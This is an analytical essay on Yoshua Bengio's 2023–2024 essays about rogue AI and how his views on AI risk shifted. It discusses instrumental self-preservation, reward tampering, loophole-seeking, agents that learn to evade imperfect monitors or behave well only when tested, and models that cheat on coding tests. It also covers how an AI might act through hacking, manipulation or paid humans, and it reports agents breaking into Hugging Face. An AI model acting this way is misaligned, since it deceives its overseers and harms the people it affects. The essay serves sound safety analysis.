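# Yoshua Bengio's Essays on Catastrophic and Rogue AI Risk, 2023–2024

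## The three essays and how Bengio changed his mind

Yoshua Bengio is a Canadian computer scientist, a professor at the Université de Montréal and the founder of Mila, the Quebec AI Institute. He shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's most prestigious prize, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun for their work on deep learning. This technique trains large neural networks on data and underlies today's AI. According to the World Economic Forum's *Yoshua Bengio*, he is the most cited living scientist in any field. In 2023 he began to warn that the technology he had helped to create could cause a catastrophe, and he explained why in three essays on his website.

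Bengio published the first essay, *How Rogue AIs may Arise*, in May 2023. It is structured like an informal proof, with two definitions and two hypotheses leading to three claims. Bengio argues for each claim, and for the second and third he adds a counter-argument and a rebuttal. The key definition is of a potentially rogue AI, an autonomous AI system whose behavior could catastrophically harm a large fraction of humans. The rest of the essay describes how such a system might come about, to help readers picture the danger more concretely and think about policies to reduce it.

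*FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks* followed in June 2023. It is a dialogue in which a skeptic asks questions and a worried respondent answers. The original had 22 questions, and Bengio added a 23rd in a postscript after readers sent him more. He wrote the FAQ first of all to clarify the arguments for himself because, he explained, he would have liked someone to convince him there was nothing to worry about.

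The third essay, *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, dates from July 2024. By then Bengio had spent a year in public debates, many of them with his friend LeCun, who does not share his fears. He was also chairing the International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI, a summary of the research by more than 70 experts and a panel from 30 countries, the EU and the UN. In the essay, he answers thirteen groups of objectors, from those who think human-level AI is impossible to those who think treaties will never work.

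### Terms the essays rely on

A language model is a neural network that learns from a very large body of text to predict the next word. Bengio had in mind OpenAI's ChatGPT, released in November 2022, and its successor GPT-4. In reinforcement learning, a system tries actions, a reward function scores the results, and training makes the actions that raised the score more likely. Developers also use this method to tune language models on human annotators' ratings. When the skeptic in the FAQ objects that AI systems have no intentions, Bengio answers that most reinforcement learning systems already have goals, since the reward function specifies them.

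Alignment is the match between what people intend an AI to do and what it does. Agency is the capacity to pursue goals by acting in the world rather than only answering questions. The chatbots of 2023 had little agency, but Bengio several times cites Auto-GPT, a program that used ChatGPT to plan and carry out tasks on the internet, as a sign of how easily people could add it.

Bengio uses two sets of terms for levels of AI ability. In the FAQ, he calls an AI superhuman if it outperforms humans on a vast array of tasks, and superdangerous if it is superhuman and would seriously threaten humanity if it had goals that could be catastrophic when carried out. In the 2024 essay, he uses AGI (artificial general intelligence) for AI that matches human experts at basically any cognitive task, and ASI (artificial superintelligence) for AI that surpasses them.

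Bengio borrows a distinction from psychology between "system 1", which is fast and intuitive, and "system 2", which is slow and deliberate. He thought deep learning had largely captured system 1. System 2 includes reasoning, a model of how the world works, a grasp of cause and effect, and a sense of one's own uncertainty. He had worked for almost a decade on adding these abilities to neural networks, and he judged the distance to human-level AI largely by how much of system 2 was still missing.

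### What he thought before 2023

Before the essays, Bengio knew about the risk but thought it remote. In *Will Machines Eliminate Us?* (January 2016), Knight asked him about warnings from Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking. Bengio replied that some people were "grossly overestimating the progress". He said an AI would not improve itself until nobody could control it, because machines learned very slowly, from millions of examples, and in narrow ways. He had sometimes thought "artificial stupidity" would be a better name for the field. He agreed that people should discuss the long-term consequences, but he worried more about misuse than a takeover, and named military uses, manipulative advertising and job losses. *Yoshua Bengio on AI progress, hype and risks*, a forum post from the same month, listed him among the researchers who publicly doubted that extinction-level AI was imminent.

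By 2019 he was taking the technical argument more seriously. In a Facebook exchange preserved in *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell argued that a machine with almost any goal has a reason to prevent people from switching it off. LeCun replied that nobody competent would build such a machine without safeguards. Bengio, acting as mediator, thought the dispute depended on whether researchers could solve misalignment. He thought it reasonable to expect that they could, though not certain, and added that such machines were "not for tomorrow". He also worried that even with good safeguards available, one greedy or foolish person could release a dangerous AI. Four years later he made a version of that worry the simplest scenario in his first essay.

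That same year he read a preprint of Russell's book *Human Compatible*, which argues that machines pursuing imperfectly specified goals could escape human control. In *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, an essay of 12 August 2023, Bengio writes that he followed the argument intellectually but "had not fully digested what it meant emotionally". He still believed that AI research was good for science and society on balance, provided that governments made some adjustments, such as rules against discrimination and a ban on lethal autonomous weapons. He thought human-level AI was decades to centuries away and that society would benefit greatly long before any danger arrived. The systems in his laboratory were so incompetent that he found them hard to fear. He also assumed that human-level AI would look quite unlike current systems, which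 made early work on its safety seem difficult.

Bengio gave a similar account to the journalist Garrison Lovely in the autumn of 2023, in Obsolete's *Yoshua Bengio on Why AI Labs are "Playing Dice with Humanity's Future"*. He said he had first come across the idea of existential risk from AI about ten years earlier. One of his master's students, David Krueger, was very concerned about it, but Bengio had not paid much attention. If asked then whether AI smarter than people would be dangerous, he might have answered that researchers would build it to do what they wanted.

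### What ChatGPT and GPT-4 changed

In the August essay, Bengio recalls that he first reacted to ChatGPT by looking for its failures. He found them and took them as evidence that system 2 was still far off. Within a month or two, however, he had concluded that the best systems had mostly mastered language and could pass for a human in conversation, which he had not expected so soon. GPT-4 then showed visible progress on reasoning, probably from more computing power, longer training and more or better data rather than any new principle. Bengio had also spent over two years on a new training approach that might close the remaining gap. The gains from scale and the possibility that this approach would work led him to abandon his old estimate.

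On 29 March 2023, Bengio co-signed an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit focused on large-scale risks from technology. The signatories asked laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, according to Mila's *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter*. In April he explained his decision in *Slowing down development of AI systems passing the Turing test*. He wrote that he probably would not have signed a year earlier, and that his main reason for signing was what people might do with the technology, especially to democracy. He stressed that the letter did not predict that GPT-4 would become autonomous, a claim he considered technically wrong. He distanced himself from "long-termism", arguing that more distant risks are more uncertain, and called himself "fundamentally optimistic".

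That post and the essay on rogue AIs were published only weeks apart, but their emphasis is quite different. The August essay helps explain why. It first struck Bengio that a malicious person could redirect a language model with a prompt or a little extra training, at almost no cost. He then read more of the AI safety literature and came to what he calls a critically important conclusion, that nobody yet knew how to make an AI agent controllable. He had known of the control problem since at least 2019, but now he thought it might arrive within years.

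The change was also personal. Bengio writes that it is painful for researchers to consider that their work may be destructive, and that thoughts of his grandson, then 20 months old, kept him from pushing the question aside. Whether he also said he felt "lost" is disputed. On 31 May 2023 the BBC ran *AI 'godfather' Yoshua Bengio feels 'lost' over life's work*, and Pringle (2023), in *One of A.I.'s 3 'godfathers' says he has regrets*, repeated the phrase in Fortune. In August Bengio denied having said this to the BBC or anyone else. By his account, he had said that the situation was emotionally challenging for people who had built their identity around doing something useful. The BBC article includes that remark and, directly after it, the quotation "You could say I feel lost." Without a recording, an outsider cannot tell which version is right, but in both he was questioning the value of his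 life's work.

### The forecast and the objections about timing

Bengio published his new estimate twice in 2023, with small differences. In the FAQ he writes that ChatGPT and GPT-4 shortened his horizon for superhuman AI from 20–100 years to 5–20 years, and he calls the new range a 95% confidence interval. The August essay gives his old estimate for human-level AI as "decades to centuries" and his new one as 5–20 years, with 90% confidence. The difference between human-level and superhuman AI matters little on his view, because he follows Hinton in arguing that a machine using the principles behind human-level intelligence would automatically surpass people. Computers calculate exactly and can share what they learn far faster than people can through speech, which carries about 39 bits per second.

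Both figures imply more certainty than the text around them. A 95% interval leaves only a 5% chance for all dates outside it combined, but elsewhere in the FAQ Bengio allows that superhuman AI may take "many more decades", and he says he hopes it does. In the 2024 essay he gives no interval. He writes that progress might continue at the same rate, or might stall and leave AGI decades away, and he recommends planning for both. This position is more defensible, and it is enough to support most of his replies to objectors.

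The skeptic in the FAQ first objects that current systems lack fundamental pieces, which could take decades or centuries to find. Bengio agrees that pieces are missing, but replies that enormous sums are going into the search, that research on system 2 is advancing, and that some current proposal could succeed within a few years. The skeptic then points out that researchers often overcome one obstacle only to discover another. Bengio agrees with this too, and says he does not assume that larger versions of existing systems will be enough. In 2024 he added that AI had passed human scores on many benchmarks, and suggested that the missing breakthrough might combine the knowledge and language skills of GPT-4 with the planning ability of AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that mastered the board game Go. Some people object that AI only predicts the next word, or will never be conscious. He answers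 that the danger depends on what a system can do and what goals it has.

These replies make it hard to rule out an early arrival, but they give much less support to an upper limit of 20 years. Bengio notes that most AI researchers, including him, misjudged by decades when something like ChatGPT would appear. That record is a reason for caution about both early and late dates.

Another objection accepts that superhuman AI may come but holds that nobody can regulate what does not exist yet, just as nobody could have written airplane safety rules before the Wright brothers flew. Bengio says he used to think this himself. His first answer is that a technology with over 100 million users is well past the Wright brothers stage. This does not quite meet the objection, since those users had ChatGPT and the question was about superhuman AI. His second answer is more persuasive. He says a good working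 hypothesis about the future system already exists, which is a current generative model with system 2 abilities added. He also cites precedents for acting without knowing the exact form of a danger. People proposed controls on atomic power in the 1910s, and the rules on biological agents do not depend on which pathogen someone uses. Monitoring, testing and licensing could apply to almost any design. In 2024 he added that laws and treaties take years or decades to put in place, while the arrival date of AGI is unknown. He admits that a lack of clear scenarios makes regulation difficult, and mentions the Collingridge dilemma, in which the effects of a young technology are hard to foresee, but the technology is hard to change by the time they are visible.

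Counted from June 2023, Bengio's forecast range runs from mid-2028 to mid-2043, so in December 2026 it is too early to judge whether it was right. The evidence so far favors the early part of the range. Goldman (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yoshua Bengio says he's found a fix*, quotes him as saying that the abilities of AI agents had grown "in an exponential way". In July 2026 a swarm of OpenAI agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face without authorization, according to RTL Today's *'We're losing control,' AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio tells AFP* (2026). Such an intrusion takes planning over many steps, and planning was one of the abilities Bengio had found lacking in the dialogue systems of 2024. OpenAI also made GPT-4, which fits his guess that the dangerous systems would grow out of existing ones.

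The claim that human-level AI is centuries away, or even many decades, is therefore much weaker than it was in 2023. Five years may have been too long a minimum, depending on the definition. The strongest systems of late 2026 may already count as superhuman if the test is "a vast array of tasks", which is a loose phrase, but "basically any cognitive task" sets a considerably higher bar. Bengio's later statements have not changed much. Fortune reports that he predicted major risks from AI models could begin in five to ten years. The Next Web's *The most-cited computer scientist alive says AI could make humanity extinct* traces the interview to the Wall Street Journal of October 2025.

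### His position in 2025 and 2026

In June 2025 Bengio launched LawZero, a nonprofit that tries to build AI without goals of its own, with $30 million in funding. That October he and Hinton joined a call to ban the development of superintelligence (BetaKit, *Canadian AI pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton join global call*). In January 2026 he told Goldman that his optimism had risen "by a big margin" over the previous three years. At the start of that period he had felt "desperate" and had no idea how to fix the problem. He said work at LawZero had made him very confident that people could build AI systems without hidden goals, but acknowledged that few others who worry about catastrophic risk share this view.

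Bengio is hopeful about what is technically possible, but he remains critical of what companies are doing. In September 2026 he told AFP that humanity was "losing control" of the technology. In *Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council*, published on 23 September, he named catastrophic misuse, concentration of power and loss of control as global threats. He rejected the companies' claim that they are trapped in a race, arguing that the race results from their own choices. He also said he was confident that AI could remain demonstrably under human control. Two months later, CBS News reported his continuing alarm in *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says*.

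On 8 October 2026, Bengio addressed AI researchers in the online publication Transformer. In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, he writes that for a long time he believed what he needed to believe to keep doing work he loved. He told himself that the risks, if real, were remote, and that somebody else would find the fixes in time. He calls this motivated reasoning. He concedes that staff at the leading companies have good reasons to stay, including access to information and resources that outsiders lack. But he argues that safety work inside the companies is not slowing the race enough, and he urges those who put safety first to leave.

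The letter puts more emphasis on motive than Bengio did in 2023, when he wrote of "looking the other way" but also listed his reasons for thinking the danger was distant. His interviews and debates from before 2023 suggest that those reasons were real. In 2016 machine learning was slow and narrow, and in 2019 he summarized Russell's case fairly while still expecting a solution. Motivated reasoning and the surprise of ChatGPT are probably both part of the explanation.

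The same diagnosis could apply to his present confidence. Bengio now leads an organization whose purpose depends on a technical solution being possible, and Canada and Germany have committed CAN$300 million to it. The October letter is partly an appeal for recruits. In August 2023, he acknowledged that cognitive biases were most likely still involved in his thinking.

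## The argument that a rogue AI could be built, and that someone might build one on purpose

In his May 2023 essay, Bengio considers whether dangerous AI is possible at all, a separate question from his forecast of when it might arrive. He starts from his definition of a potentially rogue AI, which uses the word "could", so a system can meet it without ever doing any harm.

### From biological machines to rogue AI

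Hypothesis 1 is that human-level intelligence is possible because brains are biological machines. If people worked out the principles behind their own intelligence, they should be able to build AI at least as intelligent. Bengio thinks anyone who rejects this must either believe in a supernatural ingredient or reject computational functionalism, the view that intelligence, and even consciousness, can be reduced to causal relationships and computations that do not depend on the material carrying them out. His argument needs only the claim about intelligence, since someone can doubt that a computer could be conscious and still accept that it could plan an attack.

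Hypothesis 2 is that a computer with human-level learning abilities would generally surpass human intelligence. An AI can communicate faster than a person, copy itself onto every computer it has access to, and pool what its copies learn. Developers already train large neural networks across many machines in a similar way. An AI can also read the whole internet and use far more energy than a human brain, which runs on about 12 watts. A cluster of 10,000 of the chips used to train language models draws around a million watts. Bengio acknowledges that evolution gave brains some useful learning tricks that AI still lacks. Hypothesis 2 assumes a computer that already learns as well as a person, so this gap doesn't count against it, but the gap may make such a computer harder to build.

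Under Definition 2, an autonomous goal-directed entity sets its own goals and tries to achieve them. These may be subgoals of a task a person assigned, so the definition is fairly easy to meet. An agent told to raise a firm's sales would meet it by deciding for itself which customers to contact.

Claim 1 is that, if both hypotheses hold, people could build a superintelligent AI that is autonomous and goal-directed. Reinforcement learning already produces systems that pursue goals with some success, and the hypotheses imply that such systems could be superintelligent. The part about goals is easier to accept after the Hugging Face break-in than it was in 2023, when Auto-GPT was the main example.

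Claim 2 is that such an AI would be potentially rogue unless its goals strictly include the well-being of humanity and the biosphere. Bengio rightly says this is basically a consequence of his definitions, since a system smarter than everyone could cause catastrophic harm if nothing in its goals rules it out. His example is an AI that people ask to fix climate change and that designs a virus to kill much of humanity, because the instructions did not make clear what counts as harm. Claim 2 is only about potential harm, so it would be just as true of a superintelligence that turned out to be harmless. Bengio accepts that harm may not follow and that future systems may be well aligned, but he replies that nobody yet knows how to align them well enough, and that a small misalignment could have large effects when one side is much more powerful.

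Claim 3 is that people could build a potentially rogue AI as soon as they know the principles for building superintelligence. Given Claim 1, the only other requirement is that the AI be misaligned. Bengio notes that over two decades of safety research suggest alignment is difficult, so failure is clearly possible. Even a complete solution to alignment would not refute Claim 3, because a builder could leave it out.

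If the hypotheses are true, Bengio has shown that a rogue AI is possible. He says himself that "could" does not mean "will", and he has not shown that a rogue AI is likely or when anyone will discover the principles.

### Objections to the premises

Several of the objections that Bengio answers in 2024 concern what intelligence is. He agrees that AI lacks "true" intelligence if that means thinking the way humans do, but he thinks the danger depends only on an AI's abilities and goals. He had already pointed out in the FAQ that even a virus, which has little or no intelligence, could destroy humanity.

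This deals with the objection about consciousness, but the objection about predicting the next word has a stronger version. A system that learns by imitating human writing might never do better than the people who wrote it. AlphaGo is a better answer to this version, because it outplayed the best human Go players with the help of reinforcement learning, which rewards winning rather than resemblance to human play. It is unclear whether the same method works as well where success is harder to score than in a board game.

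Bengio considers it very unlikely that AI will stop at AGI, since computers already surpass people at many specialized tasks. Some people who accept that AGI is possible expect AI to stop there because they think humans are already near the peak of possible intelligence, and he says nobody can disprove this. He also argues that AI would only need to match the best AI researchers, not every human ability, to become dangerous. A company that trained one such system could run hundreds of thousands of copies without a break, and their work would produce better systems, which would do better research. He thinks this might lead from AGI to ASI in months. The copies could also work on robotics, where AI lags, and close that gap.

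### AI research in 2026

When Bengio wrote this, he had no measurements of how much AI was speeding up AI research. The best evidence now comes from *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI systems. According to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, a small team spent 11 weeks reviewing internal performance data, training compute, staffing figures and staff surveys at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and interviewed roughly 15 employees. The team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives the earlier period as March 2024 to October 2025. Faster growth in computing power did not account for the change, and the team tentatively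 attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI.

The estimate is uncertain. Lorica reports that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on how one analyzes the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other laboratories' models. Outsiders also cannot check much of the reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, arguing that it could help other developers move faster.

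If the estimate is about right, AI must be speeding up the researchers themselves by much more than a factor of two. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains why. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment. In her model, progress comes from more training compute and better algorithms. If compute keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms must improve more than twice as fast to double the overall pace. She estimates two to three times as fast, allowing for uncertainty. Finding better algorithms takes both researchers' labor and computing power for experiments. If both matter equally and computing power stays fixed, the rate of discovery grows with the square root of labor, so two to three times the discovery takes four to nine times the labor. Because new ideas also get harder to find, Cotra raises her estimate to about ten times, with a wide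 margin of error. Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about twelve times.

These results support Bengio's account and suggest that the process can begin before AI matches the best researchers. They also point to a limit he does not mention. His hundreds of thousands of copies would have to share the available computers for their experiments, and by Cotra's square-root rule, a hundred times the labor makes discovery only ten times faster. More copies alone would therefore not turn AGI into ASI within months. Cotra still thinks the acceleration could compound, and her naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over that period.

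Google, by contrast, reports "no significant end-to-end acceleration" of its own AI research and development in *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a safety report on the model of that name. It adds that AI is automating some components while humans remain involved. Both companies' findings may be correct, since they may use AI differently and measure its effects differently. There is no longer serious doubt that AI can contribute to AI research, but it is unclear whether that contribution will build on itself as quickly as Bengio feared.

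### How a program without a body could do harm

Bengio argues that an AI could act through computers and people, in response to skeptics who accept that AI may become very intelligent but point out that a program has no body. In the May essay, he writes that an AI that discovered serious weaknesses in computer security could clearly bring about a catastrophe. In the FAQ, he adds that it could pay people, and that organized criminals would probably carry out well-paid tasks without knowing that their client was an AI. It could also manipulate someone by forming an emotional bond through conversation. He notes that some people believe conspiracy theories with a conviction far out of proportion to the evidence.

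The skeptic in the FAQ suggests air gapping, or keeping the AI on a computer with no connection to the outside world. Bengio thinks this might help but would not be enough. The operators would still have to talk to the system, and it could influence them. Companies also earn more by deploying AI widely. Finally, air gapping would work only if everyone with a copy, including bad actors, followed the same precautions.

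Hacking is the best supported of these routes, since AI agents have already broken into a real company's systems. On persuasion, Bengio cited a study from EPFL, a Swiss university, as a "red flag" in 2024. He said GPT-4 was more persuasive than ordinary people when it had the Facebook pages of the person it was trying to persuade, and he wondered what would happen if someone trained such a system further on millions of conversations. GPT-4 is now an old model, and AI companies treat manipulation as a danger. Google assesses it in its safety report alongside cyberattacks and biological, chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons. Still, changing a person's opinion is much easier than getting them to help with a massacre. Paying people may be more practical, because they don't need to know what they are contributing to.

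Control of robots matters more for extinction than for other catastrophes, because an AI that relied on people to run power stations and make chips would have a strong reason to keep some of them alive. This is consistent with Bengio's 2024 remarks on robotics, in which the systems he imagines getting rid of humanity altogether control robots and so no longer need people.

### One person with a recipe

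According to Bengio, the quickest way for a rogue AI to come into existence is for someone to build one on purpose. He lists anger at injustice, racism, cults, sociopathy and psychosis as possible motives. People with these motives do limited damage at present because they are rare and usually lack the means to kill on a large scale. A public recipe for a rogue AI would give them the means. In 2024, Bengio also considered people who value intelligence over humanity without hating anyone in particular. They might give an AI the goal of preserving itself because they would welcome its rule.

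An attacker would need very little skill to give the orders, since people can already instruct language models in ordinary language. Bengio mentions Chaos-GPT, an AI agent that somebody told to destroy humanity. The instruction was a joke and the system was far too weak to carry it out, but Bengio asks what might happen if someone gave the same instruction to an AI in five or ten years. Safeguards might not prevent such misuse, since users found prompts that got around ChatGPT's restrictions within months of its release.

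An AI that correctly understood and faithfully carried out a murderer's instructions would be aligned with the murderer but still potentially rogue under Definition 1. Better alignment methods would therefore not remove this danger unless something also stopped people from building or using AI without them.

Bengio responds to the skeptic's point that humanity has survived other dangerous technologies by comparing AI with nuclear weapons. He judges a technology by its power, autonomy and accessibility. A nuclear bomb is powerful, but it destroys one city or region, does not choose its own targets, and requires rare materials and a lot of money and expertise. Software is easy to download, and a superhuman AI could make its own plans and perhaps design a more capable successor. He estimates that restricting access by a factor of a thousand would reduce the risk by almost as much.

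The comparison works less well for building AI than for using it. In 2024 Bengio expected the cost of training the most advanced systems to grow so fast that very few organizations could afford it. A lone attacker with a recipe but no data center would be in much the same position as one with plans for a bomb but no uranium. But Bengio points out that running a finished model, or modifying it with a little extra training, is cheap. The lone attacker is therefore a serious threat mainly if he can steal or download a trained model.

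### Defenders with AI of their own

A rogue AI might fail even if someone builds one, because the rest of the world would have powerful AI too, and most of its owners would presumably want to stop an attack. A rogue AI that could defeat the humanity of 2023 might lose to a humanity with thousands of comparable systems on its side. The May essay does not address this possibility. The FAQ asks readers how likely it is that people could protect themselves, but only with "existing defensive measures", which leaves out these AI defenders.

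Bengio agrees that AI could help with defense, for example by detecting pathogens, fraud and intrusions, and that a diverse set of safe systems would be useful against a rogue one. But he adds that the defenders' systems must also be safe, which nobody yet knows how to guarantee. In 2024 he also argued that an owner's good intentions do not ensure that an AI will behave well.

Bengio's greatest concern in the FAQ is that one developer might find a better algorithm, train it with the enormous resources already available, and suddenly have a system far ahead of everyone else's. No comparable AI would then exist to defend against it. So far the leading companies have stayed close together. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that in October 2026 Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shared first place on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined measure of AI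 ability, with Google not far behind. That makes a sudden jump look less likely, though such rankings leave out models that companies keep to themselves. A large gap could still open if AI speeds up research at one company much more than at its rivals.

Bengio's other reply, from 2024, applies even if the two sides are equally capable. He argued that the outcome depends on whether attack is easier than defense, and that a rogue AI could choose a weapon that favors the attacker. His main example is a pathogen, which an attacker could develop in secret and release everywhere at once. It would spread exponentially while the defenders were still looking for a cure. He says human armies have rarely used biological weapons because the disease may infect their own side, a risk that would not deter an AI that wanted to eliminate humanity.

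This is the more convincing reply, because having more defenders does not help much if the damage happens before they can respond. But it shows only that some attacks could succeed against a well-equipped majority, not that most would. Someone must also overcome the physical obstacles to making and releasing a pathogen, and Bengio himself suggests making it harder for unregistered customers to order synthetic biology products.

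### Open weights

Bengio opposes publishing the weights of the most capable systems because he is concerned about access. A company can fix a flaw in a model it runs on its own computers, but it cannot recall weights it has published. Bengio adds that attacks on open systems are much easier to find, and that further training can bring out dangerous abilities. He compares publishing the weights to publishing the DNA sequence of an extremely dangerous virus, and believes that elected governments should make the decision rather than chief executives. He calls the question painful because he values open science.

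Bengio does not oppose open release in general. In 2024 he thought it plausible that publishing weights was doing more good than harm for safety. It let academics study the models, and the systems of the time did not seem powerful enough to be catastrophic in the wrong hands.

The best argument against Bengio is that if only a few companies control the most capable AI, they may become too strong for anyone else to check, and outside researchers can study only what those companies allow. Bengio takes this seriously, since he also fears that a company or government will abuse AI. He responds that openness would do little to spread power, because adapting a model takes expertise and only a few organizations can afford to train one. This response seems too quick, because published weights let people who could never pay for the training use the result. He proposes instead to require companies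 to share control with representatives of the public, and to give trusted researchers access to the code without letting them take it away. That would help with research, but it depends on governments being willing to confront very powerful companies.

According to Mantell and Stewart, by October 2026 the best open-weight model scored about as well on cybersecurity as the top closed models had six or seven months earlier, so defenders with the newest closed models have only a short lead. If the gap stays the same, by early 2027 anyone will be able to download a model as good at hacking as the best closed models of July 2026, the month of the Hugging Face break-in. The second half of Bengio's 2024 concession, that open models were too weak to be catastrophic, is therefore becoming harder to rely on.

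## How an AI could become dangerous without anyone intending it

Few people would want to build an AI to kill. Bengio thinks a broader set of dangers comes from people who mean no harm but cannot specify precisely enough what they want. His 2024 essay explains most clearly how this could happen.

### Loopholes in the instructions

Bengio supposes that people give an AI a main goal, G, and a safety specification, S, of what it must not do. Nobody knows how to write a formal and complete list of unacceptable acts, so S is an approximation in ordinary language, with several possible readings. If the AI can easily achieve G while respecting S, everything works well. If it cannot, a plan that satisfies only a convenient reading of S may score higher on G than any plan people would approve of. Because optimization searches for the highest-scoring plan, it is likely to find this one. The plan follows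 the wording of S but violates its intent, as when lawyers look for ways to raise a client's profits within the wording of the law.

Bengio's 2023 example is an AI told to fix climate change. Suppose its goal is to restore preindustrial temperatures and its safety rule is "do not harm people". If cheap clean energy were enough, the AI could recommend it, and the vagueness of the rule would never matter. If it is not enough, humans are the main obstacle, and plans that leave fewer of them score well. Bengio's AI then designs a deadly virus. This is a rather poor example of a loophole, since almost any reading of "harm" covers killing. A plan that secretly lowered birth rates would fit the argument better, because it would injure nobody now alive, yet almost everyone would call it monstrous. People could add a rule against it, but the AI would then search for another gap.

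Governments patch their laws in this way whenever corporations find loopholes. Bengio doubts that people would get many attempts with a superintelligence.

A recent experiment supports the first part of his argument and suggests a remedy for simple cases. In *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026), seven language models did coding tasks in which a test contradicted the written specification. Five of them cheated to pass the test, in 88% of their runs. When the researchers added one sentence saying which instruction took priority, no model cheated in 280 runs, and in all but one the agent left the test failing and reported the conflict. Clear instructions can evidently work very well when their author knows where the conflict lies, but Bengio is worried about conflicts that nobody has foreseen.

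### Understanding and obeying

In the FAQ, Bengio argues that an AI may understand what people want and still not do it. He is replying to a skeptic who thinks a superhuman AI would understand human needs and values, which would make alignment a non-problem. An AI's behavior depends on what its training rewarded. Developers who tune a model on annotators' ratings reward it for pleasing and convincing the annotators, which is different from telling the truth. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) similarly argues that alignment methods in general shift the target of optimization to the human or AI evaluator.

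*Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning* (Baum, 2026), written with Bengio and Tony Metger, analyzes how training can encourage an AI to break safety rules. An agent earns a reward for completing its mission and a penalty when an imperfect monitor detects a safety violation. Suppose that no honest method works, that cheating earns the reward half the time, and that the penalty is as large as the reward. Training then favors cheating if the monitor catches it less than half the time. The agent can come to treat safety rules as obstacles instead of as evidence about what people want. Heavier penalties or a better monitor would help, but further training can also make the agent better at evading the monitor. The agent may also learn to follow the rules only in situations that look like alignment training.

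This is a good answer to the skeptic, but it only covers what training can favor. We would need evidence from real training to know how often it has this effect.

### Instrumental goals and the hope that AI will be kind

Unlike loopholes, which arise from the wording of a rule, instrumental goals arise from the main goal itself, because some subgoals help with almost anything. An AI that has been switched off cannot finish its task, so staying in operation is useful, as are knowledge, computing power and control over its surroundings. Bengio gives the extreme example of an AI that turns most of the planet into a computer to pursue some harmless aim, and destroys humanity along the way. The FAQ borrows Russell's comparison with gorillas, which people are driving toward extinction as a side effect of pursuing other goals such as profit.

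LeCun rejects the idea that intelligence brings a drive to dominate. In his view, that drive evolved in social animals such as humans, and a machine would have it only if someone built it in. Bengio replies that no such drive is necessary, because an AI could seek power as a means to another goal. LeCun had addressed this argument in the 2019 exchange with Russell, who gave the example of a robot that cannot fetch the coffee if someone turns it off. LeCun replied that the robot has no further reason to stay on once it has delivered the coffee.

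LeCun's argument holds for short tasks with a clear end. It is weaker for an agent that runs a business or works on a research problem for months, which is the kind companies want. OpenAI now writes that persistence is valuable in a model but can amplify misalignment.

Arepo (2026) makes a broader criticism in *Instrumental convergence is incoherent*. Instrumental convergence is the thesis that agents with very different final goals will adopt the same subgoals. Arepo, who says he is not an expert in the field, argues that the thesis is defined too unclearly to yield real predictions and that philosophical forecasts of this kind have a poor record. He quotes the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow, who says AI's dangers "are not easily identified from the armchair". Arepo identifies a real gap in Bengio's argument. Power may be useful for a vast number of goals, but that does not establish how hard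 a particular AI will pursue it, or whether an easier route to its goal is available.

Some people accept that AI may become very powerful but expect it to be kind. Bengio says he wishes this were so, but answers that deals between people or countries hold only when neither side can be confident of defeating the other, and a superintelligence might not face that constraint. He adds that compassion is hard to remove from most humans, while researchers routinely change the goals of learning machines. These are good reasons not to rely on kindness, but they don't show that indifference is more likely, especially in models that learn first from human writing.

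### Reward tampering

In reward tampering, an AI takes control of the signal that scores it instead of doing the task. The 2023 essay calls this wireheading, after experiments in which an animal could press a lever to send a pleasurable current into its brain. The animal pressed the lever until it died of hunger or thirst. Bengio compares wireheading to drug addiction. Evolution gave animals pleasure as a rough guide to survival and reproduction, and a drug supplies the pleasure without helping with either.

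An AI that had taken control of its own reward would have a reason to stop people from taking that control back, so reward tampering could lead to a goal of self-preservation. The AI might then give human instructions, including those about safety, much less weight than this goal.

This scenario is possible only if the AI can reach its reward signal. In *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*, published on 11 September 2026, Bengio explains that developers use rewards only to adjust a network during training, and afterwards it behaves as if the rewards were still coming. A finished model may therefore have no signal to seize. It could still try to deceive whatever checks its work. Researchers have now observed this danger, which is less exotic than the one in the 2023 essay.

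### Corporations and small misalignments

Bengio argues that a great difference in power can turn a slight misalignment into a serious one. He uses corporations as an analogy. Society wants companies to supply useful goods without doing harm, but since that is hard to give as an order, it tells them to maximize profit within the law. This works reasonably well, but companies find loopholes, and more powerful companies find more of them. Some pollute and pay the fine because it costs less than compliance. Some lobby to change the law, which Bengio likens to wireheading because they are altering the rules meant to constrain them. He asks readers to imagine a corporation that is smarter than any existing one and needs no human staff to carry out its plans.

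The analogy with corporations makes the mechanism easy to believe, but societies have lived with misaligned corporations for centuries. Employees can refuse orders or talk to the press, and voters can together outweigh a rich company. Bengio's case depends on AI removing these checks, which would require a system that relies on people much less than any company does.

He also cites the behavior of corporations in reply to those who trust companies to build only safe AI. Fossil fuel companies and the makers of thalidomide, a drug that caused severe birth defects, had reasons to put profit before the public. With AI, a company would collect the profits while everyone shared the risk. Even sincere developers may persuade themselves that they will find a solution in time.

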